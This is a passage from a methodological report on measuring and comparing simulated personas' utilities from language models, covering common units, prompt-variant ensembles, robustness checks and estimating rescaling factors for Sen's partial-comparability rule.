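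Some researchers avoid direct scores for a related reason. *From Weights to Words* (2026) scores options with about 30 pairwise judgments each, and describes a single score from 0 to 5 as faster but more prone to drift as the model works through many options. *LILO* (2025), which uses a language model's judgments to guide a search for good options, got better results from pairwise comparisons than from direct scores between 0 and 1. These are reasons to trust comparisons more within one respondent, but they don't show that pairwise scores from different personas share a unit.

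A point budget fixes each persona's total instead of its range. Suppose personas divide 100 points among ten proposals. One that cares about a single proposal gives it all 100, while one that cares equally about all ten gives each 10. The first persona then counts ten times as much as the second on that proposal, even if both would gain the same from it. A persona that is nearly indifferent to everything still allocates 100 points, and one that opposes a proposal can't show it unless the format allows negative points.

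It is also unclear how to turn a division of points into a utility for other divisions. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), which studied people rather than models, gives the example of a participant whose ideal split among three items is 40, 30 and 30. The alternatives are 55, 35 and 10, or 20, 15 and 65. The first is better by total distance from the ideal, which is 40 points compared with 70 for the second. The second is better if we compare the item that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal amount, which is half in the second and a third in the first. The ideal split alone doesn't show which measure is right.

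### Money

Willingness to pay gives a utility difference directly. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five human labellers ranked a language model's responses and stated how much they would pay to move from a worse response to a better one. A dollar seems like an ideal common unit because it exists outside anyone's preferences.

A dollar matters less to people who have more of them. Suppose two personas would benefit equally from cleaner air, but one has an income of $40,000 and the other $400,000. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, the first might pay $400 and the second $4,000. Adding up dollars would then give the richer persona ten times the influence. The profiles in the 2025 assembly included household income, so the model could have produced this bias. A model that ignored income would avoid the bias, but its dollar amounts would be hard to interpret.

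Asking for a percentage of income instead would put both personas at 1%. But this is correct only if the value of a dollar to a person is inversely proportional to their income, which is itself an assumption about how to compare people.

### Lotteries

A lottery question makes the persona choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The gamble gives the best outcome on the list with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If we set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, the utility of the certain outcome is the value of p at which the persona is indifferent. A persona indifferent between a carbon tax and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome gives the tax a utility of 0.7.

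Researchers can find p through a series of choices instead of asking for it directly. They start at 50%, raise p if the persona prefers the certain outcome, lower it if the persona prefers the gamble, and halve the remaining interval each time. Seven consistent choices narrow p to an interval of less than one percentage point. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a similar strategy in which each choice is designed to halve the range of utility functions that remain possible.

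Noise plays a different role here than in the Thurstonian model, because the best and worst outcomes fix the scale and researchers can estimate the size of the persona's errors separately. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) does this for a simulated decision-maker instead of assuming a value for the noise scale. A persona then no longer counts for more just because its answers are more consistent.

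However, if the gamble's worst outcome is too extreme, such as an asteroid impact, a persona may refuse almost any gamble. Every ordinary policy would then have a utility close to 1, and the differences between policies would be too small to measure. Attitudes to risk also affect the answers, because a persona that dislikes gambling will give moderate outcomes higher utilities than a bolder one, even if both would be equally happy with them.

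Gerasimou (2025), in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, asks people which of two preferences is stronger, such as a over b or c over d, without using money or risk. The answers rank each person's preferences from strongest to weakest. If two people's rankings have the same number of levels, Gerasimou treats the person who ranks a preference higher as holding it more strongly. The unit is therefore a position in the ranking. Like range normalisation, this method treats everyone's strongest preference as equally strong, so it can't show that a persona cares little about everything on the list.

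### Experiments with more than one format

If formats differed only in their units, a persona's utilities in one format would be a rescaled version of its utilities in another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of agreement between formats. It gave six models nine short descriptions of a user's preferences and tested them on flights, apartments and hotels. In one type of question, the model stated the most the user would pay for an item. In the other, it saw two items with their prices and stated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times.

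Both types of answer were in dollars, so they should have agreed. If a user values two flights at $400 and $300, and they cost $350 and $280, the user gains $50 from the first and $20 from the second. The second would have to be $30 cheaper to match the first. Each model made 48 comparisons of this kind, and the two formats disagreed by more than chance in 41.7% (Qwen 3.6 27B) to 87.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) of them. In one to six of the 48, depending on the model, the formats clearly favoured opposite offers. Even the best-fitting set of dollar values differed from the average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of typical prices for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

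These results show that a shared unit of money doesn't make formats interchangeable, but not whether a rescaling factor would fix the problem. Suppose the first type of question gave values half as large, $200 and $150, while the prices stayed the same. The user would lose $150 on the first flight and $130 on the second, so the second would look better. Changing the unit alone can therefore reverse a choice when prices are involved. The study also used only one wording for each type of question and had no human answers for comparison.

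More direct evidence shows that formats can differ by more than a unit. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes work by Ren and colleagues on how well off models are in different interactions. They compared the models' own ratings with utilities inferred from pairwise choices, and found an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models. If the formats differed only in their unit, the correlation would have been 1. At 0.47, a straight-line conversion from one format to the other accounts for only about 22% of the variation. Agreement was higher in larger and more capable models, so the average may understate the agreement in a current model. The questions were also about the models' own interactions, not policies.

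Two studies come closer to an assembly by giving models roles or profiles. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) had models answer as patients, physicians and other people in healthcare. When the models rated the importance of goals from 1 to 9, their ratings varied with their role and with conditions at the clinic. When they chose between pairs of emergency department plans, their choices depended largely on which plan came first. The plans' waiting times and opening hours improved predictions of these choices for only two of six combinations of model and role. The two formats covered different problems, so we can't attribute the difference to format alone or conclude that ratings work better.

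In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used 24 personas that gave different priority to a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. They measured each persona's preferences with 15 standard choice tasks and with three games about shared resources. Preferences from the choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, although a model fitted to one game had some success in predicting the others. Choices in games also depend on guesses about what other players will do, so strategy may explain some of the mismatch. Abels and colleagues try to separate these influences by estimating preferences together with other features of decision-making, such as how precisely choices follow the player's values.

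The evidence is too limited to name a best format, especially for personas and political outcomes, but it suggests comparing a persona's utilities across formats before applying Sen's rule. If the utilities from two formats fall close to a straight line when plotted against each other, a rescaling factor can describe the difference. Otherwise, the formats imply different preferences for the persona, and the calculation needs a separate set of utilities for each format.

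### Finding a unit outside the persona

Caradonna and Raines offer a precise test of whether a common unit exists. They describe a unit as a change to the world that can come in any amount. Write φₜ(x) for situation x after t units of the change. It is a common unit for a group if

uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every situation x and every feasible amount t. In other words, the same amount of the change always adds the same number to everyone's utility. For this to be possible, everyone must prefer more of the change to less, and adding the same amount to two situations must never alter anyone's preference between them. Choosing a unit fixes each person's utilities except for an added constant. Caradonna and Raines also prove that a planner who uses only comparisons in this unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions and treats everyone alike, must add the utilities up.

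For preferences over gambles, different units lead to several well-known methods. Suppose a lottery pays Ann and Bob the same prize of $0, $50 or $100. For both, let $0 have a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1. Ann is more cautious, so $50 has a utility of 0.8 for her and 0.5 for Bob. They must jointly choose between $50 each for certain and a 62% chance of $100 each.

| Unit | $50 for certain | 62% chance of $100 | Better option |
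|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moved from $0 to $100 | 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30 | 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.24 | Certain $50 |
| Probability moved from $0 to $50 | 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 | 0.775 + 1.24 = 2.015 | Gamble |
| Equal percentage increase in the chance of every prize above $0 | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38 | Certain $50 |

Moving one percentage point of probability from $0 to $100 adds 0.01 to both Ann's and Bob's utilities, so their utilities are already in the first unit. Using this unit is called range normalisation. Moving one point from $0 to $50 adds 0.008 for Ann but only 0.005 for Bob. To make these gains equal, we multiply Ann's utilities by 1.25 and Bob's by 2. Adding the results gives a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem. The choice of unit determines the weights, which the theorem does not specify.

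If the chance of every prize above $0 rises by the same percentage, both expected utilities rise by that percentage, so their logarithms rise by the same amount. Ranking options by the sum of the logarithms gives the same order as ranking them by the product of the utilities, a rule known as the Nash product. Caradonna and Raines prove that, for a sufficiently varied group, the only common units are shifts of probability, proportional changes like this one, and combinations of the two.

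Ann and Bob both want more money, but personas who disagree about a carbon tax may have nothing similar. If the only outcomes are tax and no tax, any shift of probability helps one side and hurts the other, so no common unit exists. An assembly therefore needs at least one more outcome. If every persona ranks it below both policies, moving probability from it to either policy helps everyone and can serve as the unit. But the choice of policy then matters. Moving probability to the tax gives the tax's supporters smaller rescaling factors, and its opponents larger ones, than moving it to no tax would. A pair of outcomes outside the dispute avoids this problem, provided that every persona ranks the two in the same order. One outcome in *Utility Engineering* is a 10% fall in global poverty, and researchers could pair it with a 10% rise. Moving probability from the rise to the fall would be the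 unit, and each persona's rescaling factor would be

aᵢ = 1 / (uᵢ(poverty falls) − uᵢ(poverty rises)).

Lottery questions fit this approach best because researchers can use these two anchor outcomes as the possible results of every gamble. Ratings could also work if 0 and 100 stand for the anchors and equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in utility.

Forced choice lets researchers correct for how noisy each persona's answers are. If one persona is half as noisy as another, its utility differences on the tax and on poverty both double, so dividing one by the other removes the effect of noise. This still requires utilities that work for gambles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utility of a gamble came closer to its expected utility in larger models, which is encouraging, although they tested models without personas. But every persona may prefer falling poverty in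 every answer. The utility difference on poverty would then have no finite estimate, and researchers would need intermediate outcomes to measure it.

Money is not always a valid common unit. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Adding up the households' losses in money favours one reform, while adding them up in a valid common unit favours the other. No common unit could justify the sum in money, even though that sum uses the same reference prices for every household.

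A common unit doesn't prove that people's feelings are equally strong, and Caradonna and Raines don't claim it does. Treating a change in poverty as equally important to every persona is a moral choice with large effects. If one persona's utility gap between the poverty outcomes is a tenth of everyone else's, its factor is ten times as large, which gives it ten times the influence on the carbon tax. With a different pair of anchors, such as better and worse public health, the same persona might have a factor similar to everyone else's. Sen's rule lets researchers keep the factors from both pairs instead of choosing one pair.

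## Choosing which prompt variants to include

Sen's rule leaves a pair of outcomes undecided if even one variant, or way of asking, disagrees with the rest, so adding variants to an ensemble can remove robust judgments but never create new ones. An ensemble with a single wording will rank almost every pair, while one with every wording anyone can think of may rank none. Suppose each variant has a 2% chance of reversing a particular judgment because of a design flaw. If the flaws are independent, the judgment has an 82% chance of surviving ten variants but a 13% chance of surviving a hundred.

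Social scientists face this problem in *multiverse analysis*, where they repeat a study under many defensible combinations of choices to see whether its result holds. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects, and that there is no single correct multiverse. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known cases and found that the instability in one came from analyses that had no defensible causal assumptions behind them. It advises researchers to run only analyses whose assumptions someone is prepared to defend. This is a good standard for choosing prompts too.

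### How far the setup can change the results

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that such choices matter for simulated people. The first of its two studies used data on 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins had language models answer as each person under 252 setups, covering every combination of nine models, their settings (four temperatures or two levels of reasoning effort), three amounts of demographic information and three ways of dividing the questions between prompts.

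Scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people. Among the simulated people, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the setup. Small changes to the setup could shift it a lot. For example, with GPT-3.5, full demographic details and one item per prompt, the correlation was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. The 31 usable setups at temperature 0 alone covered the whole range, so randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain the spread.

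The second study repeated an experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023), in which a language model predicted one of a person's survey answers from the others. Cummins tested 66 setups on 500 respondents to a 2016 American election survey, and compared the associations between survey items in the real and simulated data. Across the 53 setups with enough usable answers, the correlation between the two sets of associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original experiment's data.

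Multiplying every persona's score by the same number would not have changed the correlations in the first study. The setups must therefore have changed how the personas' scores compared with one another. That kind of change can reverse an assembly's ranking.

Even so, the 252 setups would make a poor ensemble for an assembly. In 84 of them, the prompt contained no demographic information, so all 85 simulated people were the same persona. At temperature 1.5, some of the output was nonsense. An ensemble without such setups might show a much smaller spread.

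Picking the single best setup is not a simple solution. Cummins chose the setup that best matched half of the real people and tested it on the other half. In the first study, its error in estimating the correlation rose from 0.003 to 0.381. The method worked better in the second study, which had more respondents, but it still needs human data on the question being studied.

### Same question, new unit or different question

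Nobody appears to have published rules for choosing which prompt variants to include in this kind of ensemble. A reasonable test is whether a citizen could answer two versions of a question differently without being inconsistent.

| Change to the prompt | Could a consistent citizen answer differently? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, option labels, option order, paraphrase, translation | No | Include the version if a researcher would defend using it alone |
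| Answer format | The numbers may differ, but not the order of the outcomes | Include the format if it measures the relevant utility differences in a unit someone would defend |
| A new question, respondent or list of options | Yes | Leave it out, or run it as a separate assembly |

The condition that someone would use each version alone excludes prompts chosen only to make the list longer. For example, a prompt full of typing errors may keep its meaning, but no one would run an assembly with it.

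**Paraphrases.** *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) requires, among other things, that a paraphrased survey question make sense by itself and fit the available answers. The second requirement is easy to break. If "Do you support a carbon tax?" becomes "How strongly do you support a carbon tax?", the answers "yes" and "no" no longer fit.

Language models can easily write paraphrases, but the meaning tends to drift in long lists. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) used a model to write and check 50 versions of a sentence about wanting to buy sneakers. One of them mentions running shoes instead, and a person can want sneakers without wanting running shoes. It would be safer to have people check each paraphrase before they see any results.

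**Translation.** A Spanish version is easy to defend for a panel of US citizens because many of them speak Spanish, while a Korean version would suit few of the personas. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) simulated survey respondents from 28 countries using only English prompts, and it describes prompting in each country's own questionnaire language as the most direct next test.

**Option order and labels.** *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its simulated responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, average answers differed by about 0.20 between the two orders. For liberal personas, the average was 0.48 in one order and 0.26 in the other. The study used a small model, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones. Still, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) calls it standard practice to present both orders.

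Each variant should present the two options in both orders and average the results. If an ensemble counted the two orders as separate variants, a persona that always answers "A" would seem to have an extreme preference for x in one and for y in the other. The option labels can differ between variants. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) randomised the order on every call, so a bias towards the label "1" could not systematically favour either option. But it used only one set of labels for each model, so it could not check whether other labels would make preferences stronger or weaker.

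**Answer format.** An ensemble should include several formats if their units are defensible, because even small differences in format can matter. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated respondents chose either any number from 0 to 100 or a multiple of ten. Their answers were more concentrated around a few values when they chose multiples of ten. A persona that would rate two outcomes at 47 and 52 might then rate both at 50, and rescaling can't recover the difference.

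Some formats don't measure the relevant difference. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* asked personas both two-option questions and the original survey questions, which had five to nine options and asked for a first and second choice. On housing, only 2.7% of personas ranked either of the two options used for comparison first or second. For the other 97.3%, the ranked format doesn't measure how strongly they prefer one of those options to the other.

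Some changes to a prompt change the question. "Which outcome would you prefer?" and "Which outcome should the government choose?" can have different answers, since someone might want a kayak more than a carbon tax and still think the government should choose the tax. Changing the respondent also changes the question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used prompts with and without a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. That is reasonable for studying a model's own preferences, but an assembly prompt without the persona no longer asks for the simulated citizen's preference.

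Switching to a different language model may change how every citizen answers, even when the question stays the same. In Helm and Priebe's study, personas run on an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model leaned towards sneakers, while those run on a Qwen model of the same size leaned towards boots. It is best to run the whole ensemble separately on several models, so that readers can see which judgments depend on the model.

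### The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues tested several changes that keep the question the same. They also put unrelated text before the question.

| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish |
| Syntax | Capitalisation, punctuation, spacing, typing errors |
| Framing | For example, asking which option the model prefers or which it would select |
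| Option labels | A/B, C/D, X/Y, 1/2, One/Two, Red/Blue, Alpha/Beta |
| Preceding text | Long software-engineering logs |

The high Pearson correlations between versions, mentioned earlier, are not trivial, since random utilities that the researchers generated over the same range (−3 to 3) as a baseline did not match the real ones. But correlations can't detect a change of unit, while a regression could. If Spanish prompts gave utilities twice as large as English ones, regressing the Spanish utilities on the English ones would give a slope of 2.

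In one check, Mazeika and colleagues tracked the utilities themselves, measuring seven outcomes at ten points as the software logs grew longer. They found little change. For GPT-4o-mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If these are changes per point, an outcome could have moved by about 0.6 over the whole log, a tenth of the range from −3 to 3. This is modest, but seven outcomes are too few to show whether the whole scale stretched.

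All of these checks concern the models' own preferences. In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Changing the name in the prompt can therefore change the model's preferences, but the test doesn't show whether a single politician's scale stays the same when the wording changes. The simulated assembly used one prompt template for all its citizens.

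Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when comparing $3,000 with a car. When the sum was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum was $1,000, it chose the car in both. They conclude that always choosing "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick an option. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, and across many models it made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. The better predictions don't prove that the habit expresses indifference, because averaging would also help if it were a meaningless bias. Either explanation is a good reason to use both orders.

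Averaging can still change a persona's unit. Suppose a persona chooses x 98% of the time when x comes first and 60% when it comes second. The average, 79%, gives a utility difference of 1.1 under the Thurstonian model with all noise levels set to 1. Calculating the difference for each order and then averaging gives 1.6. Both methods give the same result for a persona with no order bias. The choice of method therefore affects how much biased personas count relative to unbiased ones, and researchers should make it before they see the ranking.

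### Checking comprehension and repeated answers

A variant that looks sound can still confuse the personas. One check is to add a few pairs that every persona should answer the same way, such as a 10% fall in global poverty versus a devastating asteroid impact. Another is to ask which outcome the persona would like less and see whether the answers reverse. Models sometimes fail to respond to a change in meaning. Cummins describes a study by Schröder and colleagues (2025) that reworded moral scenarios to change their meaning. People changed their ratings, but models rated both versions almost identically.

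Boresta and colleagues found that their simulated patients and physicians often chose whichever plan came first. They tested whether the plans' features and position together predicted choices better than position alone. The same check would suit a simulated assembly. If adding the features doesn't improve the predictions, there is no evidence that the answers depend on the options' content.

Researchers can check repeatability by asking the personas the same questions again in new conversations. If a persona's utilities differ as much between two runs of one variant as between two variants, the difference between variants may be noise. *Answering the persona, not the person* treats this kind of stability as specific to the setup. It repeated questions for GPT-5-mini at temperature 1 but not for Gemini at temperature 0, so its stability results cover only GPT-5-mini.

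Repeatable answers can still be useless, as when some of Cummins's setups, mostly at temperature 0 with no demographic information, gave every simulated person the same score. A variant should therefore pass both checks, at standards that researchers set beforehand. Cummins analysed only setups that gave complete answers for at least half of the participants. Researchers running an assembly could reasonably require more, since missing personas would change who is on the panel.

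Researchers should never remove a variant because its ranking disagrees with the others. That would guarantee agreement among the variants that remain.

### Wordings that move all personas together

A paraphrase can push many personas in the same direction. Helm and Priebe measured how this affects statistical tests. They created 100 shopper personas, ran them on ten models and asked whether each would be interested in buying a product a customer had described. They also split the 50 sneaker sentences into two groups and tested whether the personas preferred one group to the other. Because both groups were supposed to describe the same product, Helm and Priebe counted any significant preference as a false alarm.

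The sign test, a standard method, counts how many personas lean each way and treats each persona as independent evidence. Its false alarm rate should have been 5%, but with 50 personas it was between 31% and 72%, excluding one model that always answered "yes". If one group happens to contain a more enticing sentence, most personas lean towards that group, so 50 personas provide much less evidence than 50 independent people would.

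Helm and Priebe describe the effect with the formula

logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), pᵢ is persona i's basic probability of saying yes and pᵢⱼ is its probability of saying yes to paraphrase j. The term uⱼ is the paraphrase's effect on everyone, and εᵢⱼ is its additional effect on persona i. In the nine models they could estimate, the shared term accounted for between 9% and 48% of the variance due to wording. A shared shift in answers is not a rescaling factor, but it is a reason to keep together the answers that all personas gave under the same variant.

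Their own test uses paraphrases, not personas, as the units of evidence:

1. For each numbered pair of paraphrases, one from each message, calculate the average difference between the personas' answers.
2. Average these differences across all the pairs.
3. Reverse the sign of each pair's difference at random, calculate the overall average again, and repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these random results that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

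With 50 personas, the sign-flip test had a false alarm rate between 2% and 8%. However, it needs enough paraphrases, because the number of pairs limits how small the p-value can be. Five pairs have only 32 possible sign patterns, so the smallest p-value from testing them all is 2/32, or about 0.06. With six pairs, the minimum is about 0.03.

This test and Sen's rule can disagree because the test depends on the average over wordings, while Sen's rule requires all the wordings to agree. If x beats y by 1 unit under 18 of 20 paraphrases and loses by 1 unit under the other two, the test will find a clear preference for x, but Sen's rule will leave the pair undecided.

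The difference also affects how to divide a fixed number of queries between paraphrases and repeats. Helm and Priebe recommend adding paraphrases before repeats. For one model with 50 personas, their test detected the difference between sneakers and boots in every run with 20 paraphrases and 5 repeats, but in only 49% of runs with 5 paraphrases and 20 repeats. Averaging over paraphrases averages out their noise, which Sen's rule doesn't do. Suppose x is truly better under all 20 variants, by one standard error in each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 estimates favour x is only 3%. With four times as many repeats, the standard error halves and the chance rises to 63%. An assembly therefore needs more repeats per variant than Helm and Priebe's advice suggests.

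### Testing every combination or a sample

Changes to a prompt can combine, so testing them one at a time is not enough. In the carbon tax example, the tax wins as long as persona B's factor is less than 1.5 times A's. Suppose the ratio starts at 1, a blunter wording multiplies it by 1.3, and a longer persona profile multiplies it by 1.2. The tax still wins after either change alone, but it loses if we make both, because 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56.

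A *full factorial design* avoids this problem by testing every combination. *Multiple latent orderings* used a small one, with two wordings, each with and without a role. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten paraphrases, four sets of labels, three persona templates and four answer formats make 480 variants. With 100 personas, 200 pairs of outcomes, both orders and ten repeats, one forced-choice variant takes 400,000 calls to the model. At that rate, all 480 would take 192 million calls, compared with 1.5 million for Helm and Priebe's whole study.

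Testing a random sample of variants requires fewer runs than testing the full list, but may miss variants that would reverse a judgment. If 5% of the variants would reverse it, a random sample of 30 has about a 21% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 59 has about a 5% chance. A judgment that holds under all 59 sampled variants therefore probably holds under at least 95% of the full list. This is a weaker claim than Sen's rule makes, and should be reported as such.

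A sensible compromise is to test every combination of answer format and persona template, and to draw wordings and labels at random within each combination. Format and template seem most likely to change some personas' units more than others, and testing every combination ensures that no format is missing by chance. Four formats and three templates make 12 combinations, so five random draws for each would give 60 variants.

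### Stopping analysts from choosing the result

An analyst who wants a particular ranking can try hundreds of prompts and keep those that produce it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how easy this is. The study tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could even pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present their agreement as evidence of robustness.

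Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For an assembly, the plan should contain the full text of every variant, the exact model versions and settings, the rules for refusals, the standards for the comprehension and repetition checks, and the method for combining the results. Vaccaro mentions a worst-case summary as one option, and Sen's rule is a summary of this kind. The researchers then report every variant in the plan, including any that failed a check. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) similarly argues for publishing exact prompts along with code and data.

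Horton and colleagues (2023) doubted that preregistration was worth much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it more necessary, because they make it easier to search secretly for a preferred result. But an analyst could still run that search first, then preregister the list of variants that produced the result. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot tests, while accepting that dishonest researchers can lie. An assembly could also have someone with no stake in the ranking write the variants, and run pilot tests on outcomes that the assembly will not judge.

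Researchers should also publish which variants undo each judgment. Here is an illustrative record for the carbon tax, where A gains 3 and B loses 2 before rescaling:

| Variant | B's factor relative to A's | Total for tax minus total for no tax |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Paraphrase | 1.3 | +0.4 |
| Spanish translation | 0.8 | +1.4 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 1.4 | +0.2 |
| Willingness to pay | 2.0 | −1.0 |

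The pair is undecided only because of the willingness-to-pay variant. Readers who think that dollars give rich personas too much influence can see that the tax wins without that variant, while those who accept dollars as a unit can see that it doesn't win. If the Spanish translation had caused the reversal instead, the first step would be to check the translation.

Publishing the list also lets critics test variants the analyst left out. One further variant that reverses a judgment is enough to remove it, and running a variant takes little compute. But the new variant must pass the same inclusion rules and checks as the others, or anyone who dislikes a judgment could remove it with a badly written prompt.

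## Estimating the set of admissible rescalings

The five values of B's factor in the carbon tax record were assumptions. In a real assembly, researchers would have to estimate such values from the personas' answers. The proposed steps below combine Sen's rule with ordinary regression. The worked numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### Fitting a factor for each persona

1. Ask every persona about the same outcomes under every variant, and repeat each question several times in new conversations.
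2. Within each variant, combine the repeats into one utility per outcome, in the format's own unit (rating points, for example, or dollars). Write uᵢᵥ(x) for persona i's utility for outcome x under variant v.
3. Choose one variant as the reference. Persona i's utilities under that variant are its reference utilities, rᵢ(x).
4. For each persona and variant, find the constant b and the factor s that make this equation fit best:

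   uᵢᵥ(x) = bᵢᵥ + sᵢᵥ·rᵢ(x) + eᵢᵥ(x).

   The residual e is the part of the answer that a constant and a factor can't explain.
5. Divide each factor by the average factor of all personas under the same variant:

   aᵢᵥ = sᵢᵥ / (average of s under variant v).

The results of step 5 are the rescaling factors. The constants play no further part.

Step 5 removes any stretch that all personas share, which has no effect on the ranking. It also lets us compare formats with different units:

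| Variant | Fitted factors for A, B, C | Average | Rescaling factors for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice (reference) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 20, 30, 10 | 20 | 1, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Willingness to pay, in dollars | 100, 50, 150 | 100 | 1, 0.5, 1.5 |

Here persona B uses more of the rating scale than the others, while persona C has a high income and names large sums.

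A shared stretch can be large. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models answer a 68-question workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. A typical persona's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for the employees. If the spread shrank by the same third for every persona, step 5 would remove the whole effect. The averages don't show whether it shrank more for some personas than for others.

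### Testing for a pure rescaling

Suppose a persona rates three outcomes 0, 20 and 40 in the reference format and 0, 10 and 20 in a second format. The regression gives a factor of one half with zero residuals, so the change is a pure rescaling. If every other persona's factor is also one half, step 5 resets every factor to 1.

In a third format the same persona gives 0, 30 and 40. The middle outcome has moved closer to the top one, so the lower gap is now three times the upper one, whereas the two were equal in the first format. The best-fitting line has a factor of exactly 1, which doesn't reveal this change, but the residuals of −3.3, +6.7 and −3.3 do.

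The change can reverse a verdict. Suppose one other persona prefers the middle outcome to the top one by 15 in both formats. The top outcome then wins by 5 in the reference format (20 − 15) and loses by 5 in the third (10 − 15), although both personas have a factor of 1. The first persona's two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.96, so high correlations between variants, like those Mazeika and colleagues found, do not rule out changes in spacing that are large enough to reverse a verdict.

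Answer labels are a likely cause of such changes. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) tested language models on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and found that they favoured some labels over others with nearly the same meaning. They chose "somewhat important" more readily than "moderately important", and tended to avoid "rather important" whatever it meant in context. If a persona avoids a label, it places the outcomes that belong there at a neighbouring point on the scale, and no rescaling factor can undo that shift.

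The test for a pure rescaling needs at least three outcomes, because a line always fits two points perfectly. It also needs repeats, because noise leaves residuals too. If a persona's repeated answers have standard deviations σᵥ under the variant and σᵣ under the reference, then with m outcomes and R repeats of each, noise alone produces a sum of squared residuals of about

(m − 2)·(σᵥ² + s²·σᵣ²) / R.

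In the third format the sum is 67. If both formats had ten repeats and a standard deviation of 5, noise alone would produce a sum of about 5, so the spacing would almost certainly have changed. If the standard deviation were 15, noise alone would produce about 45, and the residuals would be no cause for concern.

If a persona answers identically every time, its ratings have no noise, and the test will reject a rescaling over a difference of half a point. Researchers should therefore also report the size of the residuals. In the example, the residuals make up 8% of the variance in the persona's ratings under the third format.

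### When the spacing changes

If the residuals are large, we can drop the factors and use the utilities themselves. For each variant v, calculate

Dᵥ = Σᵢ [uᵢᵥ(x) − uᵢᵥ(y)],

the total for x minus the total for y in that variant's own unit. Then x is robustly at least as good as y if Dᵥ is zero or more for every variant. When all the residuals are zero, this gives exactly the same verdicts as the rescaling factors.

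The result is still a partial ranking. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) states that if we take any collection of reflexive and transitive rankings and keep only the judgments they all share, the remaining ranking is also reflexive and transitive. This holds whether or not the rankings come from rescaled versions of the same utilities.

However, using whole utility profiles goes beyond a set of rescalings. Sen's model takes each person's preferences as known and leaves only the units open. With whole profiles, a persona's preferences can also vary between variants, and it may even prefer x under one and y under another. This weakens the link with the Pareto rule, since "everyone prefers x" may be true under only some variants. An undecided pair also becomes harder to interpret, because the cause could be that we don't know how to compare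 the personas or that we don't know what some of them prefer.

The regression helps to distinguish unstable preferences from unknown units. Researchers can run the test once with the whole profiles and once with the residuals removed. If a pair is undecided only when the residuals are included, the cause is unstable preferences, and a better common unit won't settle it. Building any comparability set that mixes variants also requires the rescaling factors.

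### Joint set or range set

The last column of the table above contains three combinations of rescaling factors, each made up of the factors that all personas received under one variant. These three combinations form the *joint set*. The *range set* contains every combination in which A's factor is 1 and B's and C's factors each lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

The range set always contains the joint set and is usually much larger. It includes combinations that no variant produced, such as a factor of 1.5 for both B and C in the earlier example of a blunter wording, and these can undo a verdict that holds under every variant. With 100 personas and 60 variants, the joint set has at most 60 combinations, while the range set can have 2¹⁰⁰ extreme points.

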